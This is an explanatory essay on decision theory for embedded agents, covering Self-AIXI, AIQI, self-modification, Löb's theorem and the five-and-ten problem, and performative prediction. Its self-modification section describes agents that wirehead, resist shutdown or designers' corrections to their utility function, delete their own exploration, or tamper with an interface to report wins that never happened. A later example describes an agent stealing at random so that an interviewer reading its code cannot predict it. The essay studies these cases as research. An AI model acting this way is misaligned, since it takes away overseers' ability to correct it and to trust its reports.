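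The best argument for actualism is that if the professor follows the possibilist's advice, she will probably bring about the worst of the three outcomes. An editor who knew her habits would hope she declined. A possibilist can reply that the editor's hopes don't determine what the professor ought to do, since she is the one person who can ensure the review gets written. The best argument for possibilism is that actualism lets people escape their obligations by being unreliable. Actualists would say the professor must accept if she were certain to write the review, so they excuse her only because of her bad habits.

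Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, point out that intuitions about such cases depend on the stakes. Accepting would look reckless if declining were worth 9.9, but if declining were worth 0.1, accepting would look right even for someone who would probably fail. They propose that an agent should take the action with the highest expected value, given the chances of her own later choices. With a 10 per cent chance of writing, the professor should accept only if declining is worth less than 1. Their argument for this rule relies on the disputed claim that there are not yet any facts about what someone will freely do, only chances. But a planner can use the same calculation without that claim by treating the 10 per cent as its own uncertainty about what it will do.

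If there are such facts, Cohen and Timmerman prefer a hybrid view with more than one kind of "ought". Timmerman explains that a practical "ought" takes a person's shortcomings into account, so it can require her to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later. On this view, the professor morally ought to accept and write the review, but practically ought to decline.

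### Planning the future or predicting it

AIXI uses optimal value, since it searches every sequence of actions and observations assuming that its later choices will be the best ones. It would value accepting at 10. The assumption is justified because, after accepting, AIXI will run the same search, find that writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth 0, and write. As long as AIXI controls its later actions, it follows the policy its search assumes, so by its own beliefs the on-policy and optimal values are equal.

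The assumption fails when something else can interfere with those actions. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot cleaning up after a nuclear accident, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. If the robot's history records what it actually did, AIXI sees bad actions followed by bad results, which gives it no reason to doubt that good actions would have had good results. So it keeps going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

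An agent that predicted its own actions from experience could learn to stay out. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define such an agent, which they call Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it has a Bayesian mixture of environments, ξ. It also has a mixture of policies, ζ, which serves as a model of itself:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) × π(a | h)

The weight ω(π | h) is its degree of belief, after history h, that it is following policy π. When it takes an action a, it updates each weight by Bayes' rule:

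ω(π | ha) = ω(π | h) × π(a | h) / ζ(a | h)

A policy gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than the mixture did.

Self-AIXI optimises only its current action and assumes that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. It calculates the value of each action under that assumption and picks the one with the highest value. By this estimate, the chosen action is at least as good as the behaviour the self-model predicted. The action then becomes part of the history, so the self-model learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the next choice can improve on that.

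Catt and colleagues wanted a theory for programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which search for good moves and train a network to predict what the search will choose. They compared small, computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five simple environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

A planner must also decide whether to update its self-model on an action before evaluating that action. Suppose the professor gives a weight of 0.1 to a conscientious policy that always accepts and writes, and 0.9 to an idle policy that accepts one invitation in a hundred and never writes. With these weights, accepting is worth 1. But accepting would be evidence that she is conscientious. If she updates on it first, the weight of the conscientious policy rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 0.92, and accepting is worth 9.2. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues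 (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that one equation in the original paper omits this update, which they think was a mistake because the rest of the paper includes it. Self-AIXI treats its current action much as an evidential decision theorist would if it makes the update, and much as a causal decision theorist would if it doesn't.

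### When an agent wrongly distrusts itself

Catt and colleagues prove that, under Self-AIXI's mixture of environments, the expected value of its policy approaches the optimal value if three conditions hold. The true environment must be among the hypotheses in ξ. Self-AIXI's own policy must be among those in ζ, or it might never learn to predict itself. The policy must also be "sensible off-policy", which limits how far the agent's expected behaviour can fall short after actions it doesn't take.

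Call the difference between the optimal value and the agent's value at some history its shortfall. Consider the next action that leads to the largest expected shortfall. On average, this must be at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall after the agent's own next action, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. If the agent could also gain less than β on average by changing a single action, then its total shortfall is less than

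β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9, this bound is ten times β when α = 0 and a hundred times β when α = 0.1. Once α reaches about 0.11, there is no bound. As the self-model learns to predict the agent's actions, β shrinks towards zero, and the shortfall shrinks with it.

Catt and colleagues left open which interesting classes of policies contain Self-AIXI's own policy. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using reflective oracles, idealised devices that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. But Wyeth objects that the third condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to get from one island to another. It could easily swim across, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. If it isn't sure that it would swim, it may never jump in and so never learn that it would.

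The same thing can happen with the professor's choices. Suppose a Self-AIXI agent receives an invitation every month, believes it would write only 10 per cent of the reviews it accepts, and learns nothing about this from accepting. It values accepting at 1 and declines. If it accepted, it would compare 10 for writing with 0 for not writing, and write the review. Its self-doubt is therefore mistaken, unlike the human professor's. It declines every month, so it never sees evidence that would correct the mistake. The off-policy condition excludes this case, because the self-model predicts a shortfall of 9 after accepting and none after declining.

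Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, make Self-AIXI explore by picking a random action with a small probability τ. They prove that the agent's value then gets close to optimal and stays there, even without the off-policy condition, provided the true environment and the agent's own policy are among its hypotheses. How close it gets depends on τ, since some of its actions will always be random.

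This can take decades. Suppose the agent gets one invitation a month. With τ = 0.02 and two possible answers, it accepts by chance about once in a hundred months. Suppose also that its 10 per cent estimate carries as much weight as ten earlier acceptances, one of which led to a written review. The agent then needs to write nine more reviews before its estimate passes one half (10/19) and it starts accepting on purpose, which takes about 75 years.

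AIXI would have accepted the first invitation, because it always trusts itself. For the same reason, the cleaning robot goes back into the radiation, and Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable. He proposed that an agent with strong enough initial trust in itself would come close to optimal behaviour and could still learn that its actions go wrong. He has since found a gap in his proof and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

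### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent can also change its later behaviour deliberately. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model this by giving every action two parts, an ordinary move in the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself. Ordinary learning doesn't count as modification, since a learning algorithm is a single policy. But an accident can count, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer, which replaces its policy.

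In a second version of the model, the agent chooses a new utility function (the rule that scores outcomes), and its later selves pursue whatever scores highest under it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that plays chess through a text interface. Its designer wants it to look for good moves, but the program discovers it can type a command that sets its utility function to 1 in every situation.

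Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Suppose the program now wins half its games, with a win worth 1 and anything else worth 0. After the change it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, and would win, say, 5 per cent of them. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of value function, which give these results per game:

| Value function | Scores the future by | Assumes later moves come from | Value of no change | Value of the change |
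|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new utility function | Either policy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The present utility function | The present policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Realistic | The present utility function | The new policy | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a hedonistic agent, any policy that always sets its utility to the maximum is optimal, whatever else the agent does. In the worst case, the agent's only remaining goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving its new scores, and it could be hard to stop.

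An ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its policy, because its calculation leaves out how a change would affect its later moves. It might type the command or not, and it might also swap its policy for one that plays at random. Everitt and colleagues say that designers typically build ignorant agents when they assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself. AIXI's search is built on this assumption, so AIXI can't predict what the radiation will do to the cleaning robot.

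A realistic agent refuses because it evaluates its options by on-policy value, which assumes the policy that will actually choose its future actions and judges the results by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal by this measure, every policy it later adopts will choose actions as good as the first policy would have chosen. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way. The theorem covers only histories that actually occur, so a new policy may behave badly in situations the agent never reaches.

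A realistic agent may behave in ways its designers don't want. If they made a mistake in its utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant it to keep learning what to value, it may modify itself to stop learning. If they added random exploration, the agent may remove it, since exploring usually lowers the reward it expects. A realistic agent might therefore delete the random actions that Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI needs to correct its self-doubt.

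Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, and that the outside world doesn't respond to the modification itself. Their theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the interface to make it report wins that never happened, which would change the agent's observations but not its utility function.

### Learning values from someone else's history

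Self-AIXI calculates on-policy values from a model of the environment and a model of itself. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has neither. It predicts its future reward directly from the history and the action it is considering, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, apart from occasional random choices.

AIQI learns these predictions from past actions and the rewards that followed. It adds up the discounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, H, and rounds the total to one of M levels. Each total becomes known only after H steps, so AIQI inserts totals into its history at intervals of N steps, with N large enough that the earlier totals are always complete. A Bayesian mixture of predictors then learns to forecast the next total.

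Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen distance ε of the optimal value and stays there, if its hypotheses include the true distribution of rewards under its own policy. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1, their conditions limit random choices to one in a thousand steps and require at least a thousand levels. They allow totals over 66 steps and an interval of 104. An earlier theorem rules out this guarantee for any deterministic policy, including AIXI's, when ε is below a quarter.

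The proof treats the whole history as generated by AIQI's own policy. At first, AIQI may undervalue an action because AIQI handles the consequences badly. As its later choices improve, so do the rewards that follow the action and AIQI's predictions.

This can fail if someone else produced the history. Kim and Lee construct an example that closely resembles the professor's choice. In a two-step version, taking action 1 twice earns a reward of 1, taking action 1 and then something else earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns 0.2. The policy that produced the records follows action 1 with a second action 1 only one time in ten, so starting with action 1 earned an average of 0.1. AIQI learns this average correctly and starts with another action, except when it explores. If it had started with action 1, it would nearly always have taken action 1 again and earned the full reward,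 because the records also show that repeating action 1 earns the reward.

AIXI does not make this mistake when it learns from the same records. It learns what each pair of actions earns, then works out its own best continuation instead of adopting the one in the records. In 2002, Hutter proved more generally that if any policy can learn to behave optimally from histories that a given policy produced, AIXI can too. AIQI's errors come from the other policy's second step, so an engineer can give AIQI the missing evidence by letting it act for itself. When it happens to start with action 1, it will usually take action 1 again, and the rewards will then reflect its own behaviour.

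## Can an agent know what it will do and still weigh the alternatives?

A planner such as Self-AIXI can predict its later actions and still compare the actions available to it now. The comparison is harder if the agent also predicts which one it is about to choose.

Suppose a robot can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and cares only about how much money it gets. Its world model includes its own policy, and under that policy it takes the $5. If the robot tries to work out what would happen if it took the $10, the usual definition of conditional probability gives

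P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(takes $10 and gets $10) / P(takes $10) = 0 / 0

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knows its own behaviour will hit this error for every action it doesn't take. The robot has a perfect policy-relative model, but can't learn from it that a different policy would earn more.

One way to avoid dividing by zero is to treat conditional probability as basic, instead of defining it as a ratio. Hájek prefers this approach in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. The probability of getting $10 given that the robot takes the $10 can then have a value even though the robot is certain not to take it. But the laws of probability don't determine that value, so something else must. The robot could set it to one or to zero without contradicting its other beliefs.

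### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theorists have two main ways of supplying it. *Evidential decision theory* treats the action as evidence about the state of the world. It gives action a the value

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

where s is a possible state of the world and u(a, s) is how good the outcome would be. In its standard form, due to Richard Jeffrey, P(s | a) is a ratio, so the theory has no value for an action with probability zero.

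*Causal decision theory* asks what the action would bring about. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula

U(a) = Σₖ P(K) × u(a, K)

Each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. For the banknotes, one hypothesis is that the robot keeps whichever note it takes. If the robot is certain of this, taking the $10 is worth 10 even if the robot is also certain that it will take the $5, because the formula never divides by the probability of the action.

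The two theories differ when an action is a sign of something it doesn't cause, as with the woman whose taste for bananas is a sign of a coming migraine. Hájek notes that causal decision theory may need self-prediction too in such cases. Suppose a robot knows that a fault jams its left drawer and also tends to make the robot reach left. The more likely the robot thinks it is to reach left, the more likely it will think the drawer is jammed, so a change in the first estimate can change which drawer looks better.

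So both theories can require an agent to assign a probability to the action it is choosing. Several philosophers have argued that an agent can't or shouldn't do this.

### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Hájek's example is a choice between red and white wine at dinner. A friend may think the diner has a 70 per cent chance of ordering white, and the diner may have thought so herself that morning. But some philosophers hold that she can't rationally assign any probability to ordering white while she is making up her mind. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi later gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

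Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that deliberation crowds out self-prediction. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one. On the strong thesis, she doesn't give them probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts the strong thesis but states the weak one as the requirement that she regard each option as a serious possibility. This differs from Rabinowicz's wording because something with probability zero can still be a serious possibility. For example, a fair coin tossed forever might fail to land heads half the time, although the probability of this is zero.

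The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from an old way of measuring belief. Suppose someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for $90, a ticket that pays $200 if it rains. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45. In the argument, this rate counts as her probability of rain.

Spohn argued that this method fails for bets on one's own choices. Suppose the diner prefers white, and having red instead would be as bad for her as losing $4. She will pay $10 for a ticket that pays $15 if she orders red, because the $5 gain more than makes up for having red. But she won't pay $4 for a ticket that pays $6, because the gain is only $2. Both tickets cost two-thirds of the prize, yet she accepts one and refuses the other, so she has no betting rate for ordering red. Spohn concluded that she therefore has no probability for it.

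Levi's version supposes that she does have a betting rate, and works out what it would have to be:

1. While she is choosing her wine, someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she orders white. She now has four options: white or red, with or without the ticket.
2. She prefers white and can make sure of getting it, so she loses nothing by ordering white and paying any price up to $10 for the ticket. Her betting rate for white is therefore one.
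3. If her probability is her betting rate, she is certain that she will order white.
4. If she is certain that she won't order red, then red is not one of her options.
5. Her only options are therefore the best ones, and the rule "choose the best option" never rules anything out.

Levi thinks that a rule of choice must sometimes exclude an option, so he concludes that an agent should not assign probabilities to her own options. She could have such probabilities, and he doesn't say that assigning them would be contradictory, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" that she couldn't use to calculate the expected value of anything.

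### Which step is wrong?

Rabinowicz first rejects the inference from the four options to a betting rate of one. The diner may be willing to order white *and* pay $10 for the ticket, but it doesn't follow that she would buy the ticket on its own. If she had any doubt that she would then order white, she would be risking $10 to gain nothing. Similarly, a motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he is unsure he will swerve. Levi replies that the diner chooses the wine and the ticket together, so she can't be in doubt about ordering white. If she considers the ticket on its own, she is no longer deliberating about the wine.

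That reply doesn't affect Rabinowicz's second objection, which is that probabilities shouldn't be equated with betting rates. He grants that the diner has no betting rate for her own choice. But this is because the offer of a bet changes what she is likely to do, so her response can't measure what she believed before the offer. Hájek gives an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake in a panic, and his confidence would drop. This doesn't show that he assigned no probability to falling asleep before anyone mentioned the money.

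Rabinowicz also describes a bet that could measure such a probability. Suppose the diner thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will order red. She is offered a price for a ticket that pays $10 if she orders red, and she must accept or refuse it before learning whether she will be the buyer or the seller. At $3 she expects to break even either way. At $4 she would lose a dollar on average as the buyer, and at $2 she would lose the same as the seller. If she judges each deal by its worse side, she will accept only $3, which implies a probability of 0.3. The deal gives her no reason to change her order, because she has no idea which side she will be on. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this uncertain, so the method would seldom work in practice.

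Joyce rejects the same equation. According to Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, he thinks the probabilities of one's own acts are hard to measure but coherent, and that agents need them. On his account, a decision is partly a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. As the diner comes to see white as the better choice, she grows more confident that she will order it, and her confidence is justified because it leads her to do so.

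Hájek rejects the equation too, along with later parts of the argument. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since she may have evidence that she sometimes doesn't. Even if she is certain that she will pick the best option, she may still have to deliberate to find out which one it is. And being certain that you won't do something doesn't make you unable to do it. The diner who is sure she will order white can still order red. Likewise, the robot could easily reach the $10 note, but it has no estimate of what that option is worth.

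Hájek argues that the strong thesis also has unwelcome consequences. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is certain that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq while he deliberates, he can't assign one to his wife's worrying either.

Spohn had a simpler argument that doesn't depend on betting. The diner will choose the wine she likes best, however probable that choice is, so the probability has no role in her decision. Rabinowicz answers that using the probability could save her time, because she needn't think hard about an unattractive option she is unlikely to choose.

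### A later defence

*Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) argues that Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) look for a defensible version. They think that gaps in a person's probabilities are common and harmless. Suppose a detective was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent confident, and she doesn't have a new figure yet. Deliberating about what to do also updates one's beliefs, so it should leave similar gaps.

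Liu and Price's main argument depends on what philosophers call *transparency*. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look at the sky, not into your own mind. Similarly, if you ask yourself what you will do before you have decided, you think about what would be best to do. In one of their examples, a guest house owner asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and also whether he expects to order it. While he is still deciding, the second question only repeats the first. Hájek had objected that a person has more evidence about her own choices than onlookers do, so it would be odd if they could assign probabilities to those choices and she couldn't. Liu and Price agree that she has a special source of knowledge, but say that she gets this knowledge by deciding, so she cannot also treat herself as a subject to predict.

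Liu and Price keep the link between probability and choice that the critics reject, but only within Frank Ramsey's theory of belief from the 1920s, which defines a person's probabilities by the gambles she would accept. They show that in this theory, a bet on her own action only adds a prize to that action. Her response shows whether the prize is big enough, not how likely she thought the action was. But they concede that on other definitions of probability, the thesis that she has no probabilities for her present options fails. For example, a person might carry a phone that predicts her choices from her past behaviour. If we count the phone as part of her, she does have such probabilities.

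A computer program can store a prediction of its own next action, just as the phone does, so the strong thesis is implausible as a limit on what a program can represent. But Liu and Price find a principle that both sides accept, which is that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) finds no good argument for banning self-predictions from deliberation entirely, but holds that the standards for an ideally rational and strong-willed person still apply to some extent to people who fall short of them. On this view, Professor Procrastinate could consider her bad habits when deciding whether to accept the review, without treating "I probably won't write it" as a reason not to write it.

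The robot still can't work out from any of this what the $10 note is worth. If it gives taking the $10 any probability above zero, the ratio exists, and the size of that probability need not affect the result. The difficulty arises when the robot tries to work out the value of an alternative from a forecast that excludes it, and forbidding the forecast doesn't give the robot that value.

### A proof that makes itself true

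A robot that reasons by proof can end up with an answer that is worse than none. In the *five-and-ten problem*, as Demski and Garrabrant present it, the robot and its world are both computer programs, and the robot can read both. The world's program pays the robot $5 if it takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. The robot's program spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of this form:

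"If the robot takes the $5, it gets x, and if the robot takes the $10, it gets y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The robot takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the robot always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none.

The explanation uses two facts from logic. The first is that an "if … then" statement in formal logic is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. If the robot doesn't take the $10, then "if the robot takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if the robot takes the $10, it gets a million dollars".

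The second fact is Löb's theorem, from 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove, about some statement, "if this statement has a proof, then it is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. With □P for "P has a proof", this is

□(□P → P) → □P

Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

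Now let P be the statement "if the robot takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the robot takes the $10, it gets nothing". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The robot's search will then find it, unless it first finds another proof that favours the $5. Either way, the robot takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the robot takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is also true, because the robot doesn't take the $10.
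4. So if P has a proof, P is true. This follows from the two programs, so the proof system can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
6. The robot finds a proof and takes the $5.

The proof is correct, and P is true. But P is true only because of the robot's policy, and the robot uses P to choose that policy. Demski and Garrabrant call such a statement a spurious counterfactual. Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the robot more likely to find the proof.

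The result depends on the details of the search. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses a robot that looks for a payoff for each action separately and then picks the action with the highest payoff. The argument works for this robot only if it knows enough about the order of its own search, for example that it would find a proof of "if I take the $10, I get nothing" before any proof that the $10 pays something. A robot that tried short proofs first would take the $10 here, because it is easy to prove that taking the $10 pays $10. But Demski and Garrabrant explain that this is not a general solution, because the spurious proof can be the shorter one if someone rewrites the world's program so that it behaves the same but is harder to analyse. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* also argues against using proof length to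 separate real counterfactuals from spurious ones.

### Doing what you have proved you won't do

A reply in the online discussion *Issue with the 5 10 problem* points out that a program that proves it will take the $5 still decides what to do with the proof, and could take the $10 instead. Vladimir Slepnev built an agent on this idea in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), and credits it partly to Vladimir Nesov. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately, which Slepnev calls "playing chicken with the universe".

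If the system proves only truths, the rule blocks the spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. The robot can prove, from the world's program alone, that taking the $10 pays $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays nothing, it could prove that it won't take the $10, since both can hold only in that case. The rule would then make it take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. The robot therefore finds only the real payoffs, $5 and $10, and takes the $10.

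Benson-Tilsen proves that something like this rule is unavoidable for the agents he studies, which check possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and stop at the first one they can prove. To guarantee the best choice, the order must start, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any that could occur. The robot could prove that taking the $10 pays an infinite amount only if it doesn't take the $10, but the proof would lead it to take the $10.

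The rule works by preventing the robot from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about an agent that sabotages its own self-knowledge, and adds that an agent able to edit its own program might delete the rule. Slepnev's version also needs an idealised device that can tell whether any statement has a proof.

The rule is dangerous if the proof system contains a false assumption. Suppose an engineer adds the axiom "this robot never drives off the balcony" as a safety guarantee. The robot can now prove in one step that it won't drive off the balcony, so the rule makes it drive off.

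### Trying every action now and then

An agent that uses probabilities could avoid dividing by zero by allowing for the chance that its hardware will fail and change what it does. Demski and Garrabrant show that such an agent can still misjudge the actions it rarely takes. Suppose a robot always takes the left-hand corridor unless a cosmic ray damages its computer, which happens on one trip in a million. When damaged, it turns right and crashes. The probability of a crash given a right turn is then one. This figure is accurate, but an undamaged robot can't use it to judge whether the right-hand corridor is safe.

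Learning from experience doesn't necessarily correct such an estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between the two banknotes and takes its probabilities from a *logical inductor*, a kind of simulated betting market on mathematical statements. Suppose the richest trader in the market bets that taking the $10 would pay less than taking the $5. The bet is cancelled if the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent trusts the market and takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

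The usual remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε. If the robot in the corridor turns right at random on one trip in a hundred, it turns right about 10,000 times while undamaged for every time it does so while damaged. If the corridor is safe, the probability of a crash given a right turn falls from one to about one in 10,000. In the banknote example, an exploring agent learns that the $10 pays more, and then takes it except when exploration makes it take the $5.

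The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent too sure of its next action should take a different one, a probabilistic variant of playing chicken. Exploration can also do harm, because an agent that makes many decisions will sooner or later try something disastrous.

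Exploration can mislead an agent even when the agent survives it, because it shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants a guard who would never steal. If the agent steals only on rare, random occasions, the interviewer can't predict the theft and may not think it worth punishing. The agent's records will therefore show that stealing is profitable. But if the agent normally stole, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

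### Setting the action from outside

The third remedy is to treat the action as an intervention. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes that the agent reason about a counterfactual version of itself, with a given action substituted for the one its program would choose. To evaluate the $10, the robot replaces its own program with one that simply takes the $10, and works out that it would then receive $10. Löb's theorem causes no trouble, because a proof that the original robot takes the $5 doesn't apply to the replacement. The robot needs no randomness and can know exactly what it will do.

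This amounts to using an action-conditional model to compare the options, as causal decision theory recommends. Benson-Tilsen agrees that substitution gives correct answers in any world that responds only to the agent's action. Here the robot can get the model by reading the world's program, but a robot that learned its model from records of always taking the $5 might have no evidence about what would happen if it took the $10.

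The agent must also know which part of the world to replace. This is easy in the five-and-ten problem because whoever wrote its two programs had already separated the robot from everything else. Demski and Garrabrant consider making this separation most of the difficulty. An embedded agent has to identify itself within the world, which may contain more than one copy of it.

Suppose two robots run identical programs in separate rooms. Each can either take $5 for itself or have $10 sent to the other. A robot that intervenes on its own action holds the other robot's action fixed, so it finds that taking earns it $5 more whatever the other does. Both robots reason this way, so both take and each gets $5. A robot that treats its action as evidence expects the other to make the same choice, so it expects $10 if it sends and $5 if it takes. Both robots then send, and each gets $10.

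Causal decision theorists can reply that taking is still right, because neither robot's choice affects the other's. But the robot could have replaced both copies of its program at once, and then intervention would have favoured sending. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as entirely under its control, and programs that are only similar as much less so, but they leave open how to calculate the difference.

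## What happens when a forecast changes the choice it forecasts?

Slepnev's agent, which plays chicken with the universe, takes any action it can prove it won't take. A much simpler robot can likewise do the opposite of what other people forecast. Suppose it stands where a corridor divides, facing a screen that shows a forecast of which way it will turn. It is programmed to turn right if the screen shows "left" and left if the screen shows "right".

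No definite forecast on that screen can be correct, even if the forecaster has read the program and knows how the robot will respond to each word. She can still predict the turn correctly as long as the robot doesn't see her prediction. If she puts "right" on the screen and writes "left" in her notebook, the notebook will be correct.

This is consistent with the rule that a policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. The screen is part of the robot's environment, and anyone who knows what it will show can work out the turn. But no word on the screen will match the turn the robot then makes. The forecaster can hide a prediction from the robot in a notebook, but a robot that forecasts its own turn can't hide the forecast from itself, because the program that receives the forecast also makes the choice.

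### Can an agent contain a model of itself?

A separate difficulty is that an agent's full model of itself would be as big as the agent, as MIRI points out about Emmy, an embedded agent. If the robot's memory holds a million bits, a model that listed every one of them would fill the memory and leave no room to model the corridor.

The contrary robot's program is two lines long, and the forecaster at the screen could store thousands of copies of it, so the program's size is not why she fails.

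The size argument also applies only to models that spell everything out. A description can be much shorter than a list of details, and a program can even contain a complete description of itself. The trick works in English too:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it prints the whole instruction. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that implies a programmer can give any program access to its own complete text. A robot with its own program's text and a record of its inputs has all the information that determines its next turn. MIRI similarly allows for an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the starting conditions of its world but can work out their consequences only roughly.

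The robot still has to work out what its description implies. Suppose it runs that description to find out which way it will turn. The simulated robot does what the real one does, so it starts a simulation of its own, and so on without end. Counting steps also shows that the robot can't finish. If it decided in n steps, simulating all of them would take at least n steps and using the answer would take at least one more, so n would have to be at least n + 1. MIRI points out that two agents get into the same loop if each runs the other's program to see what it will do.

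The robot could look for a shortcut that predicts its choice without running its whole program. If a program always turns left, for example, a short proof can show that it will. But if the contrary robot feeds the shortcut's answer into its own decision, every answer is wrong. Alan Turing used this construction to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a robot instead does whatever the shortcut predicts, every answer is right, so the calculation gives no reason to output one answer rather than another.

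### When can a published forecast come true?

Economists met this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the first formal reply to two papers from 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction of prices could still come true. In the other paper, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts.

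Let R(p) be the probability that an event happens if the published forecast gives it probability p. A published forecast is correct when

R(p) = p

Such a p is a *fixed point* of R. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that there is always at least one if R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil and a square. The square's diagonal runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. Anyone who draws the graph of R from the left edge to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, has to touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point R(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts made up of many numbers.

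A contrary robot can make every forecast wrong because its reaction jumps. Suppose the screen now shows the probability p that the robot will turn left, and the robot turns left if p is below one half and right otherwise. The true probability of a left turn, R(p), is 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise, so it never equals p. If the robot instead turns left with probability 1 − p, a forecast of one half is correct. Even a very steep reaction has a fixed point if it is continuous, though the forecaster must find that point precisely. If R falls steadily from 1 to 0 as p goes from 0.49 to 0.51, one half is correct, but a forecast of 0.505 makes the true probability 0.25.

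Jumps also occur where nobody is being contrary. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 60 per cent, and a student has a 55 per cent chance of graduating without help and a 70 per cent chance with it. If the forecast is below 60 per cent, she gets help and her chance is 70 per cent, so the forecast is too low. If the forecast is 60 per cent or more, she gets no help and her chance is 55 per cent, so the forecast is too high.

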